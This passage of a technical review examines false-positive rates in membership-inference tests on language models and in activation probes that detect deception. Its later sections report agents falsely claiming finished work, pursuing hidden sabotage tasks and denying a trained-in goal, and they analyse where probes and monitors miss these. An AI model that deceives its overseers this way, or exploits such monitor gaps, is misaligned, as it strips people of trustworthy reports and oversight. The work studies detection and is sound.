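| Model size | 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | 1 to 32 billion parameters |
| Text | The Pile, without duplicates | Nine sources from three phases of training |
| Non-members per test | 1,000 | 100 to 937 |
| AUC of blind classifiers | 0.490 to 0.505 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Best AUC | 0.513 | 0.68 |

Much of the gap comes from mathematics problems. *OLMo-Detect* includes three sets of problems from purpose-built collections such as GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The eight attacks that worked best overall had an average AUC of 0.86 on these sets and 0.59 on everything else. On GSM8K, Zlib reached 0.99 against the largest model. Shi and colleagues considered whether the model had seen these problems more often, but one of the three sets occurred only 1.5 times per member in the training data and was still easier to detect than web pages that occurred nine times.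 They don't establish why the problems are so easy to detect.

On pre-training text, the kind of data in the Pythia tests, Zlib's AUC was 0.59. Model size may explain some of the remaining difference, since average AUCs rose between the 1-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models. Repetition may also explain some of it, because the web pages occurred many times and Pythia's examples had no duplicates.

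The matching may also be imperfect. The same eight attacks had average AUCs of 0.50 on academic papers and 0.57 on mathematical web pages, two sources with held-out files. The averages were between 0.59 and 0.64 for ordinary web pages and code, where the members had passed a quality threshold and the non-members had failed it. A remaining difference in quality would produce this pattern, though other causes are possible. For example, the rejected code files were slightly more repetitive than the accepted ones, which could affect both the model's loss and the compressed size.

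The blind check might not reveal such a difference. Shi and colleagues had already matched the two groups on word frequencies, the only information a bag-of-words classifier uses, so a result near 0.5 is partly due to the matching. For most sources, the classifier also had only a few hundred texts, whereas Wang and colleagues trained theirs on thousands and tried several representations. LAION-MI had also passed a check for average differences, but Das and colleagues still found rare characters that identified members.

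Matching also changes which texts the results apply to. The matched web pages are just above the quality threshold, so they are the worst that the developers accepted. A random sample of the training pages had an average quality score of 0.131, about seven times that of the matched members. The matched academic papers all date from within a few weeks of December 2022, because the held-out papers do, while a random sample of the training papers had an average date of early 2014. The TPR and FPR from such a narrow selection may not hold for ordinary pages and papers.

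Shi and colleagues excluded some kinds of text entirely. They found no suitable unused text for Wikipedia, and no candidates for arXiv papers or a collection of mathematical proofs and code passed the overlap filter. They decided against matching on more characteristics because each additional one leaves fewer texts to choose from. The tests are already small, and some have only 100 non-members, far too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%.

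### Non-members that resemble a member

Filtering out overlapping text makes the labels clearer, but it also removes the non-members that an attack is most likely to flag. Rezaei and Liu (2022) studied this problem for image classifiers. They ran five attacks, took the members with the highest item scores, and looked for non-members with nearly the same activations in the classifier's last layer before its output.

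They obtained these neighbours in three ways. They searched a second public collection for the most similar images with the same label, generated new images with a model that starts from a member's activations, and made small changes to real non-members until their activations resembled a member's.

The table shows results from the first method for a CIFAR-10 classifier. It includes attacks described earlier and two others. Watson and colleagues' attack compares the loss on an image with the average loss of models that were not trained on it. Rezaei and Liu's attack compares the loss on an image with the loss on similar generated images. The second column is the lowest nonzero FPR each attack achieved on ordinary non-members. The last column is the FPR on neighbours at the same threshold, calculated from the ratio Rezaei and Liu report.

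| Attack | FPR on ordinary non-members | Ratio | FPR on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 17.5% | 4.3 | 75% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.049% | 363 | 18% |
| Watson and colleagues | 0.029% | 117 | 3.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues (LiRA) | 0.011% | 103 | 1.1% |
| Rezaei and Liu | 0.009% | 365 | 3.3% |

An average FPR can hide a much higher rate on non-members that closely resemble members. Suppose that one non-member in 1,000 is a close neighbour of a member, and that an attack flags 3% of these neighbours and 0.01% of the other non-members. The average FPR is 0.013%, only 0.003 percentage points higher than it would be without the neighbours. But if a dispute concerns a particular photo, and the model may have trained on a very similar one instead, the relevant rate is 3%.

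Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks identify groups of similar images that a model has memorized, but cannot reliably tell which image in a group was in the training data. The three newest attacks did better than this suggests, leaving more than 96% of the neighbours unflagged. The exact ratios are also uncertain, because CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images and a rate of 0.011% corresponds to at most six or seven of them. The classifier was also heavily overfitted, with 98.5% accuracy on its training images and 74.6% on new ones.

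The FPR also depends on which neighbours are chosen. It fell when Rezaei and Liu added less similar images or started from members with lower scores. With the third method, altering images, LiRA's FPR on a CIFAR-100 classifier was about 11%, but these images were designed to resemble a member, and the changes were visible at the strongest setting. In some tests with generated images, Rezaei and Liu's own attack seemed almost immune to false positives, but they found that it was partly distinguishing generated images from real ones, the same kind of shortcut as distinguishing old Wikipedia pages from new ones.

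Rezaei and Liu compare membership inference to forensic science. In some older studies of firearm examiners, the gun that had fired the ammunition was always among the options. In a later study without this guarantee, the FPR rose from 0.02% to 1.5%. Membership tests usually include the exact training examples, but a real investigator may have only a similar image, such as another photo of the same person. In DNA analysis, experts adjust the probability of a chance match to the population relevant to the case, because genetic variants differ in frequency between ethnic groups.

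## Can the rate be known for one deployed model?

Most of the false-positive rates discussed so far are averages over many non-members. A publisher who accuses a company of training on a particular article needs a narrower figure, the chance that the test would flag that article even if the model had never trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that no outsider can find this chance for a large commercial model, so membership inference cannot support the accusation. They focus on "training data proofs", evidence that would convince a third party such as a judge, in disputes such as the lawsuits of Getty Images against Stability AI and the New York Times against OpenAI.

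### The chance of a false accusation

Zhang and colleagues define the rate with a thought experiment. A developer has collected a dataset D that contains the text x. The developer flips a coin and either trains on all of D or removes x and trains on the rest, D₀. A false positive occurs when the developer removed x but the test flags it anyway:

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], with f trained on D₀.

Here f is the model, T(f, x) is the item score of the text x, and S is the range of scores that count as evidence of membership. The text is fixed, and the probability is over training runs, which differ in random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

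For a small classifier, researchers can estimate this probability by training many models without the example, as the offline version of LiRA does. For a model like ChatGPT, an outsider knows neither D nor the training procedure, and could not afford to repeat the training even if they knew both.

Evaluators therefore usually run the test on texts that their one model cannot have trained on and count how many the test flags. This gives an average over texts for a fixed model, which can be very different from the probability above. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a model that never trained on x gives it a loss of 0 or 1 with equal chance, depending on the training run, while every other non-member always has a loss of 1. The accuser flags any text with a loss below 0.5. Half of all models trained without x would lead to a false accusation, so the true FPR is 50%, but the FPR measured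 on other non-members is 0%. Testing a million of them would still give 0%, and the rule of three would then put the upper limit at 0.0003%.

The example is extreme, but the easy and hard photos showed that two examples can have very different false-positive rates at the same threshold. An outsider with only one model cannot tell whether the disputed text is an unusual example.

Non-members that closely match the target text reduce the problem of comparing old texts with new ones. Evaluators usually match them by comparing texts from just before the model's cutoff date, the date of its newest training data, with texts from just after it. But the accuser can then test only texts from just before the cutoff, which the developers may never have collected. OpenLLaMA, for example, has a cutoff of February 2023, but its developers may have downloaded the research papers in its training data much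 earlier, in which case no paper from that February would be a member. Recent texts have also had less time to spread across the web, so the model is less likely to memorize them. And some developers add newer data without changing the official date, so the supposed non-members may be members.

### Unpublished drafts as controls

An author could also compare the published text with versions that were never shared, as Maini and colleagues proposed for newspaper articles. If the published version was chosen at random from several drafts, and the model assigns it a much higher probability than the others, the model presumably trained on it.

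One of Zhang and colleagues' two objections is that final versions are usually more polished than drafts, so a model might rank them higher even if it wasn't trained on them. An author could avoid this by randomly choosing which version to publish.

The more serious objection is that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" were equally likely. (Zhang and colleagues chose Leo and Osborne because they are about as common in Britain as Harry and Potter.) Suppose also that a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data would include encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. The test would therefore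 flag the books even though the model never trained on them.

To measure the FPR correctly, someone would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne everywhere on the web, including in everything the books inspired, and then retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues see the same weakness in a lawsuit in which writers pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, because a model could have learned to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

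The size of this effect must depend on how widely people discuss a text. It may be negligible for an article that nobody quoted, but the accuser would have to show that nobody quoted it.

### Random canaries

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting something random that nobody will discuss. Before publishing a page, the owner draws a string x uniformly at random from a set X of possible strings and hides it in the page, for instance in code that browsers do not display. Such a string is called a canary. Later, the owner obtains the model's loss on every string in X, ranks them from the lowest loss to the highest, and makes the accusation only if the planted string is in the top k. The false-positive rate then satisfies

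FPR ≤ k / |X|,

where |X| is the number of strings in the set.

Any model trained without the canary has a fixed ranking of the strings in X, and at most k of them can be in the top k if ties count as the worse rank. The owner's draw had no influence on the model, so the canary is equally likely to be any of the |X| strings. The chance that it is in the top k is therefore at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every model that the training could have produced, so it also holds on average over them, and nobody has to train a second model.

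If a news publisher gives each article a random nine-digit identifier, there are a billion possible identifiers. A planted identifier that ranks in the top 1,000 has an FPR of at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. The publisher can get the same limit without checking all billion if the planted identifier ranks first against a random sample of 999,999 others.

Randomizing the text also deals with the example of a string that gets a loss of 0 half the time. If one of 1,000 candidate strings behaves this way, the owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing it, so the probability that it causes a false accusation is 1 in 2,000. For an owner who has drawn that string, the risk is still one half.

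The bound assumes that the draw was random and that the canary did not affect anything else the model trained on. A meaningless string that only web crawlers read should meet the second assumption. The first is harder to prove to a court, because an owner could query the model and then present a string with a low loss as the planted one. Depositing the list of identifiers with a third party before publication would settle this.

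Owners with many articles also need to account for the number of tests. A publisher who tests 10,000 articles and accepts any identifier in the top 1% should expect 100 false positives from a model that trained on none of them. With a threshold of one in a million per article, the chance of any false positive is about 1%.

Canaries are much better at avoiding false accusations than at detecting members. A crawler may strip out hidden text, and a model may not memorize a string it saw once, so a low rank doesn't show that the developer left the text out of training. The owner also needs access to the model's loss, and the method can't be used for texts already online without a canary.

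### Watermarks and verbatim copying

A watermark spreads the random signal through the whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a language model that writes or rewrites the text slightly favours the green ones. A model that later trains on enough of this text learns the same preference. The owner then counts the green tokens in new text generated by that model. Since the key was random, a model that never saw watermarked text should not systematically favour them.

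Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage with 28 green tokens where about 9 would be expected, which would happen by chance with probability 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. That number comes from research on detecting AI-written text, where the other possibility is that a person wrote the passage. In their example, the model also repeats the owner's text word for word after seeing its opening, which would be strong evidence even without a watermark. They cite Sander and colleagues, who could detect a watermark when as little as 5% of the training text carried it. One publisher's articles would be a far smaller share of a large model's pre-training data.

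The count assumes that the green tokens are independent, so the test must not count a repeated phrase each time it appears. It must also exclude phrases the model copied from the prompt. A human author would also have to let a language model rewrite the text, which many would refuse.

The remaining option is to make the model reproduce the text, as plaintiffs in several lawsuits have done. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test. Suppose that the accuser tries a set P of prompts, and that a model trained without x could continue them in any of |U| equally plausible ways. Each prompt then has a 1 in |U| chance of producing x, which gives

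FPR ≲ |P| / |U|.

If each of 50 positions had two plausible tokens, |U| would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and an accuser who tried 1,000 prompts would have an FPR of about one in a trillion. Zhang and colleagues use the opening of a New York Times article about Russian bounties on coalition troops, which ChatGPT continued as the newspaper had printed it, although many other continuations would have made sense.

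Plausible continuations are not equally likely, however, and nobody can count them. If each token of a 50-token passage has a 90% probability given the previous ones, as in a standard licence notice, a model has a 0.5% chance of producing the passage in one attempt and would almost certainly produce it at least once in 1,000. Researchers therefore use long, unpredictable passages and short prompts that don't reveal the rest of the passage. The studies that Zhang and colleagues cite did this and found no evidence of false positives.

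Zhang and colleagues accept an FPR here that they cannot calculate, which is a looser standard than the one they apply to membership inference. For a long, unusual passage, the probabilities are so small that even a large error in |U| would hardly matter. A more practical limitation is that a model can memorize an article from quotations and copies on other sites, so verbatim output proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the developer took it from the owner's site.

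### A list with a limited share of errors

Some researchers limit the error rate across a list of texts instead of testing a single text. A copyright holder with thousands of works could present a list of those that a model trained on, with a limit on its false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of wrong entries. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) accept that a rigorous test for a single text is intractable for large models, and offer a method for producing such lists, called PTDI. They call the FDR the "false identification rate". Their motivating case is a lawsuit in which Strike 3, a film company, accuses Meta of infringing the copyright of at least 2,396 films. At an FDR of 5%, a list of that length could be expected to contain up to about 120 wrong entries.

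The method starts with a calibration set of n texts that the model certainly did not train on. Each candidate text gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration texts that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration texts score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A non-member from the same source as the calibration texts has at most a 0.5% chance of a p-value this low, by the same ranking argument as for thresholds set on held-out non-members. The non-member and the calibration texts are then exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order.

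The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the m candidates from the lowest p-value to the highest and compares the k-th p-value with k × α / m, where α is the target FDR. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this limit and flags the first k texts. The table shows an example with ten candidates and a target FDR of 10%.

| Position k | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
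| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2% | Yes |
| 3 | 3.3% | 3% | No |
| 4 | 3.8% | 4% | Yes |
| 5 | 12% | 5% | No |
| 6 to 10 | above 20% | 6% to 10% | No |

The procedure flags the first four candidates, including the third, because the fourth is the last one within its limit. If all ten candidates were non-members, a cut-off of 4% would flag 0.4 of them on average, which is 10% of a list of four.

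The exact limit on the FDR is the target α times the share of non-members among the candidates. If half the candidates are members, a target of 10% gives an FDR of at most 5%, and the list is shorter than necessary. PTDI corrects this by estimating the share of non-members and multiplying every p-value by it. It bases the estimate on the highest p-values, where there should be few members. If all 1,000 candidates were non-members, about 100 would have p-values above 0.9, so if only 40 do, about 40% of the candidates are non-members. PTDI refines this calculation by giving the most weight to p-values closest to 1. The correction makes the guarantee approximate. Liu and colleagues describe the control of errors as strict, but they prove it only in the limit as the number of candidates approaches infinity.

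The procedure also needs enough calibration texts to produce small p-values, because with n calibration texts, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). To flag 800 texts out of a million at a target of 5%, the 800th-smallest p-value must be at most 0.004%, which requires at least about 25,000 calibration texts.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* uses the same procedure on image classifiers. The attacker gets the candidates' scores from the target and the calibration scores from surrogate models trained on data from the same source as the target's training data. The guarantee therefore also requires non-members to score the same way on the surrogates as on the target. In a test with LiRA, where half the images were non-members and the target FDR was 15%, the measured FDR was 14.5%. The paper describes this as close agreement, but its theorem limits the FDR to 7.5%,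 which is the target FDR multiplied by the proportion of non-members. A mismatch between the surrogates and the target could explain the excess. For a large language model, most accusers could not train suitable surrogates.

### Paraphrases instead of known non-members

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection*, do without a calibration set by using ten machine-written paraphrases of each text as its controls. They adapt this approach from "knockoffs", artificial copies that statisticians use to see how often a method selects irrelevant variables.

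The item score is based on the gradient, which measures how much training on a text would change the model's weights. Training on a text the model has already seen should change them less. For each text, Hu and colleagues calculate W, the score of the original minus the average score of its paraphrases. For non-members, W should be positive as often as negative, so the number of texts with W below −t estimates how many non-members have W above t. If W is above t for 100 texts and below −t for 9, the estimated FDR is (1 + 9)/100, or 10%. The procedure uses the lowest t at which this estimate meets the target.

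The table shows the FDR that Hu and colleagues measured at a target of 10%, after fine-tuning each model on the members.

| Dataset | GPT-2 | Pythia (1.4 billion parameters) | GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 19.7% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| XSum (news summaries) | 23.8% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| BBC news articles | 10.1% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the method controls the false discovery rate (FDR) on XSum and the BBC articles, but the FDR for GPT-2 on XSum was more than twice the target. They also wrongly treat the FDR as another name for the false-positive rate.

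Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to the paraphrases, which must be interchangeable with the original for a model that has seen neither. A paraphraser has its own style, and a model may assign that style a higher or lower probability than a human author's. The objection to unpublished drafts also applies, because the web may contain quotations from the original but not from its paraphrases.

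Averaging over many paraphrases can also make W asymmetric, even when the texts are interchangeable, which would guarantee symmetry around zero with a single paraphrase. Suppose nine in ten texts score 0 and one in ten scores −10, for originals and paraphrases alike. The average over many paraphrases is about −1, so W is about +1 for nine in ten non-members and −9 for the tenth. The procedure would estimate one false positive for every nine that occur. However, Hu and colleagues found a roughly symmetric distribution for non-members among the BBC articles, so the size of this effect probably varies between datasets.

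The method also needs the model's gradients, which companies with closed models don't provide. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the method's dependence on a good paraphraser.

### Can tests on WikiMIA support the guarantee?

Liu and colleagues compared PTDI with the knockoff method on the same models and scores. On WikiMIA with Pythia, at a target FDR of 5%, PTDI had an FDR of 4.94% and the knockoff method had one of 13.11%.

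The comparison favours PTDI because of how Liu and colleagues built the calibration set. In each run, they split WikiMIA randomly into two halves, calibrated on the non-members of one half, and used the other half as candidates. The non-members in both halves are all recent pages, so they are exchangeable by design, and the FDR should meet the target whatever the scores measure. In a real investigation of old pages, the non-member candidates would also be old, but the test includes no old non-members.

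The word-count classifier from the previous section, which ignores the model, could therefore pass the same test. If someone calibrated it on new pages, it would list mostly old pages, which WikiMIA counts as members. It would produce the same list for a model trained on no Wikipedia pages, and every entry would then be wrong.

The XSum results are better evidence because Hu and colleagues split the dataset into members and non-members at random. PTDI also met its targets on XSum, while the knockoff method sometimes missed them. But the models in this test were fine-tuned on the members, and fine-tuning data is much easier to detect than pre-training data.

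On WikiMIA without fine-tuning, PTDI found few members at strict targets. At a target of 10%, it identified between 0.47% and 5.9% of the members across three models and three kinds of item score. The lowest figure is an average of about two members per run. With roughly 400 calibration texts and 860 candidates, PTDI flags either at least about ten texts or none, so most of the runs behind that figure probably flagged nothing.

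Liu and colleagues highlight a higher figure, 86% of the members detected for the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, at a target of 50% non-members among the listed texts. But only 48% of the texts in WikiMIA (789 of 1,650) are non-members, so a list of every text would meet that target and include all the members.

### Where the two sides still disagree

The lay summary of *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* presents the method as a change of goal, which does not refute the argument about single texts. For a list of texts, the change solves part of the problem. The p-values compare texts under one fixed model without retraining it, and a text with an unusual loss adds at most one wrong entry. However, the guarantee covers the list as a whole and does not identify the wrong entries. Liu and colleagues criticize the average FPR because it can hide high error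 rates in subgroups of the data, but the FDR can hide them too.

The main disagreement is now about the calibration texts. Liu and colleagues suggest using texts written after the cutoff date or private documents that were never online. Zhang and colleagues reject both as controls because newer texts differ in content and private documents have never influenced other writing. If either difference makes published non-members score higher than the calibration texts, the non-members' p-values will be too small. For example, if 5% of published non-members score above a level that only 1% of the calibration texts reach, a p-value of 1% understates the chance of a false positive fivefold. Liu and colleagues concede that a large difference between the two groups could invalidate the guarantee. They suggest weighting the calibration texts as a possible remedy, but choosing the weights would require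 knowing how the groups differ.

Zhang and colleagues still consider membership inference sound for researchers who train the models themselves, and for differential privacy audits in which the auditor controls the training data. They also accept it as a filter for choosing which generated texts to check for memorized passages, because a false positive there only wastes some of the investigator's time.

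### Evidence for a court or auditor

The kinds of evidence differ in the access they require and in whether they work for texts that are already online.

| Evidence | What the accuser needs | Usable for texts already online? |
|---|---|---|
| Canary in the top k | The model's loss on chosen strings, and proof of the random draw | No |
| Watermark | Text generated by the model, and the secret key | No |
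| Long verbatim passage | Text generated by the model | Yes |
| List with a limited FDR | Item scores, and non-members comparable to the candidates | Yes, if such non-members exist |
| Match in the training data | Access to the data | Yes |

For older works, a long and unusual passage that the model reproduces is the strongest evidence an outsider can obtain. A high membership score helps an outsider decide which works to try, but it is weak evidence by itself.

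For new works, a publisher can use canaries to make a list of articles flagged as training data, with a limited FDR. An identifier's rank divided by the number of possible identifiers is a valid p-value, because the bound k/|X| on the false-positive rate holds for every k. If the publisher draws each article's identifier independently, it can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values to get the list. This requires no calibration set and no assumption about how the articles compare with other texts.

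An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the disputed text. If the developer will not share the data, a random sample of each source that the developer set aside before training would be almost as useful for checking a list. Those texts would be as old as the members and just as widely quoted, so they would meet the assumption behind PTDI by design. The auditor would need a way to verify that nobody trained on the sample.

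## What does an activation probe's score say about false alarms?

A developer testing an activation probe has an easier task than an outsider testing for membership, because the developer can run the probe on as much harmless text as needed. The false-positive rate still depends on which harmless text the developer picks and on whether the rate counts single turns or whole conversations. Research on detecting deception has examples of both problems.

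### From labelled text to an alarm

Researchers usually build a probe in five steps:

1. They collect positive and negative examples. For deception, the standard training data pair the same statement under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive, as *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) explains. A false statement is a lie only if the model knows better. In their honesty tests, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, therefore use only questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie.
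2. They run the examples through the model without changing its weights and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle. Each token yields a list h of several thousand numbers.
3. They fit a logistic regression, which finds weights w and a constant b such that s = w·h + b tends to be high for positives and low for negatives.
4. They combine the tokens of a text into one item score, for example by using the mean, the maximum or the last token. Researchers call this step pooling.
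5. They set the threshold for a chosen FPR on text without the behaviour.

How a probe's token scores are pooled affects its false-alarm rate. Suppose a 1,000-token report contains a lie in ten tokens that each score 5, while the other tokens each score −1. The mean is −0.94, close to the −1 of a fully honest report, while the maximum is 5. But with the maximum, a single stray high score among 1,000 honest tokens causes a false alarm, so a threshold that works for short texts may be too low for long ones.

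In early work of this kind, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that these probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception that was not in the training data.

Some later papers report the TPR at an FPR of 1% as well as the AUC, and one can rise while the other falls. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on emails, using one to ten positive examples and either as many negatives or far more. When they tested the probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised the average AUC by 0.012 but lowered the TPR at 1% FPR by about three percentage points.

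A logistic regression also has a default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports the TPR of its lie detectors at that threshold and leaves the false-positive trade-off to future work, though it notes that a deployed detector would need a strict limit on false alarms.

A threshold can also fail on new data even if the scores still partly separate the two classes. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a probe called Apollo had an AUC of 0.91 on a varied set of deceptive answers, but 0.68 on a test where a system prompt gave the model a secret. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.5, so it flagged deceptive and honest answers at the same rate.

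### One probe, three figures

The probe in *AgentDecept* shows how a probe can have a near-perfect AUC but a low detection rate. The benchmark gives AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and adds pressure, such as a corrupted attachment or a limit on searches. In one run, an agent used up its search quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all of them. A language model judge compares such reports with the log of the agent's actions and labels a run as falsification if the agent explicitly claimed something the log contradicts.

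The probe uses activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that processes the finished transcripts but did not write the report. The probe can detect a contradiction between the report and the log, but it has no access to information available only to the model that wrote the report.

Each run's score is the highest score of any token the agent wrote. The test used 332 runs by Gemini models, with thresholds set on neutral turns.

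| Target | Runs with / without it | AUC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 2% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any kind of deception | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

All the falsification figures come from the same scores, and the AUC depends only on their ranking. If the AUC compares whole runs, as the counts suggest, there are 37 × 295 = 10,915 pairs of a falsifying run and another run, and the other run scores higher in about 229 of them. On average, then, about six of the 295 other runs, or 2.1%, score higher than a given falsifying run.

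The probe's ranking is excellent, but many of the falsifying runs score close to a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, seven of the 37 falsifying runs score above the threshold. At 2%, 21 do, and at 5%, all 37 do. These detection rates are rough because there are so few positives. The 95% interval for the 56.8% detected at 2% runs from about 40% to 73%.

The second row covers falsification, omission of a material fact, and evasive wording. Only two of its positive runs contain no falsification, yet the share caught at a 2% false-positive rate drops from 21 of 37 runs to 14 of 39. The combined detector raises an alarm when any of three probes crosses its threshold, so each probe probably needed a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

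The false-positive rate also depends on the choice of neutral turns. When an agent admits failing at a task, its text resembles a false report much more than an ordinary turn does. A 2% rate on neutral turns may therefore understate how often the probe would flag honest admissions of failure.

### From turns to conversations

*AgentDecept* measures detections per run but false alarms per turn. A user or a reviewer is more likely to care how often an honest conversation sets off at least one alarm. If each turn has an FPR of q and the turns are independent, the rate for a conversation of n turns is

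1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The runs in *AgentDecept* average 16 turns.

| FPR per turn | 16 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 39.5% |
| 2% | 27.6% | 63.6% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 92.3% |

To limit false alarms to 1% of 50-turn conversations, the probe would need an FPR of about 0.02% per turn, or one in 5,000. By the rule of three, it would take about 15,000 harmless turns with no false alarm to show this.

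Real turns are not independent, so a 1% false-alarm rate per turn could mean that anywhere from 1% to 50% of 50-turn conversations contain a false alarm. The share is lowest when the same few conversations produce all the false alarms, for example because they concern an unusual topic, and highest when no conversation produces more than one.

The published figures for *AgentDecept* narrow this range. Suppose that a threshold misses a share m of the falsifying runs and flags a share F of the others. Every missed run then ranks below every flagged honest run, so at least m × F of all pairs are in the wrong order. The share of wrongly ordered pairs is 1 − AUC, which gives

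F ≤ (1 − AUC) / m.

At the 2% threshold, m is 43.2%, so the probe flags at most 0.021 / 0.432 = 4.9% of the runs without falsification. At the 1% threshold, the limit is 2.6%. Both limits are far below the 28% and 15% we would expect if turns were independent. Either the false alarms cluster in a few runs, or the neutral turns used to set the thresholds score higher than ordinary turns in the test runs. At the 5% threshold, the probe misses nothing, so the formula sets no limit, and the rate per run could be as high as the 56% in the table or higher.

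A tester can avoid the calculation by setting the threshold on whole honest conversations of realistic length. This takes more data, since a 1% false-positive rate allows only two or three false alarms in 295 honest runs.

### Sabotage and lies in the FIBS tests

In their work on FIBS, Hollinsworth and colleagues count both rates per step, where a step is one agent action and its result. They use the same probes for lies and sabotage, trained on 152,980 transcripts labelled by whether the model makes a statement it believes to be false. To test for sabotage, they add the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each step and insert the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn. If the agent is working on a hidden task, "No" is a lie. The item score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers, which cancels any tendency to score high in a particular context.

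The test set, SHADE-Arena, has 14 scenarios in which an agent either does only its normal task or also pursues a secret one. The positives are the first step that a judge marks as part of the secret task and every step after it. The negatives are the steps before it and every step of the honest runs. For four of the nine models, the table shows the probe with the highest TPR at 1% FPR.

| Model | Probe | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
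|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | EFC | 14.0% | 18.9% | 28.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Linear | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% |
| Kimi K3 | EFC | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | EFC | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |

The linear probe averages the results of simple probes at several layers. EFC combines activations from six layers and uses how they vary together across tokens. The highest AUC on SHADE-Arena, 0.987, is close to the 0.979 for falsification in *AgentDecept*, but at an FPR of 1% the best probe catches 73% on SHADE-Arena and 19% in *AgentDecept*. The units differ, so the gap does not show which probe is better. A sabotaging agent can also be detected at any of several steps, so the share of sabotage runs with at least one alarm should be higher than the share of steps with an alarm.

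Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the negatives in the test itself, which fixes the false-positive rate at 1%. For Qwen3.5-397B, that is 169 false alarms among 16,896 harmless steps, so the estimate is fairly precise for these 14 scenarios, but it doesn't show how the same threshold would perform in new ones. In a second environment, BashArena, the same question produced false positives in the long runs, and they switched to a more specific one, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?"

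A language model used as a monitor can also produce false alarms through refusals and blocks by the provider. When Claude Opus 5.5 monitored the Qwen agent, these affected 4.8% of the harmless steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues count them as the highest level of suspicion, so any threshold that flags one flags them all. The monitor therefore has a TPR of 0% at an FPR of 1% or 2%, but catches 62.6% of the positive steps at an FPR of 5%.

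For lies about hidden goals, they report the TPR at an FPR of 2%. One test used a model trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials. The model also denied the goal when the system prompt said the user was on the free tier, but the probe caught 2% of those denials, no better than chance.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not "believe" that it has the goal. If it doesn't, its denials are honest and the 2% that the probe flagged are false alarms. If it does, the probe missed 98% of the lies. We can't tell which from the labels, because the correct label depends on what the model believes.

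### Prompted and spontaneous lies

Most tests use lies that a researcher has asked for, because models rarely lie unprompted. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) measures how much this matters. A system prompt gives an AI assistant some embarrassing facts, and a user asks about them. The researchers count a deceptive answer as prompted if they added an instruction to deceive, and as spontaneous otherwise. They trained one set of probes on answers the model wrote and another on ready-made answers.

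| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous share of the deceptive answers | 271 of 2,979 | 122 of 2,928 |
| AUC for all deceptive answers | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| AUC for spontaneous lies, probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| AUC for spontaneous lies, probe trained on ready-made answers | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged at the working threshold | 9% | 2% |

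For prompted lies, the AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 in all four combinations of model and training data. The separate AUCs for prompted and spontaneous lies compare each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same question, so differences in question difficulty do not affect them.

The overall AUC stays high despite the failure because spontaneous lies are rare in the test set, making up only 4% of the deceptive answers for the larger model. A probe that ranked every prompted lie correctly and guessed at random on the spontaneous ones would have an overall AUC of 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5, or 0.98, which matches the figure in the table. The proportions would probably be reversed in real use, since few users instruct a model to deceive them.

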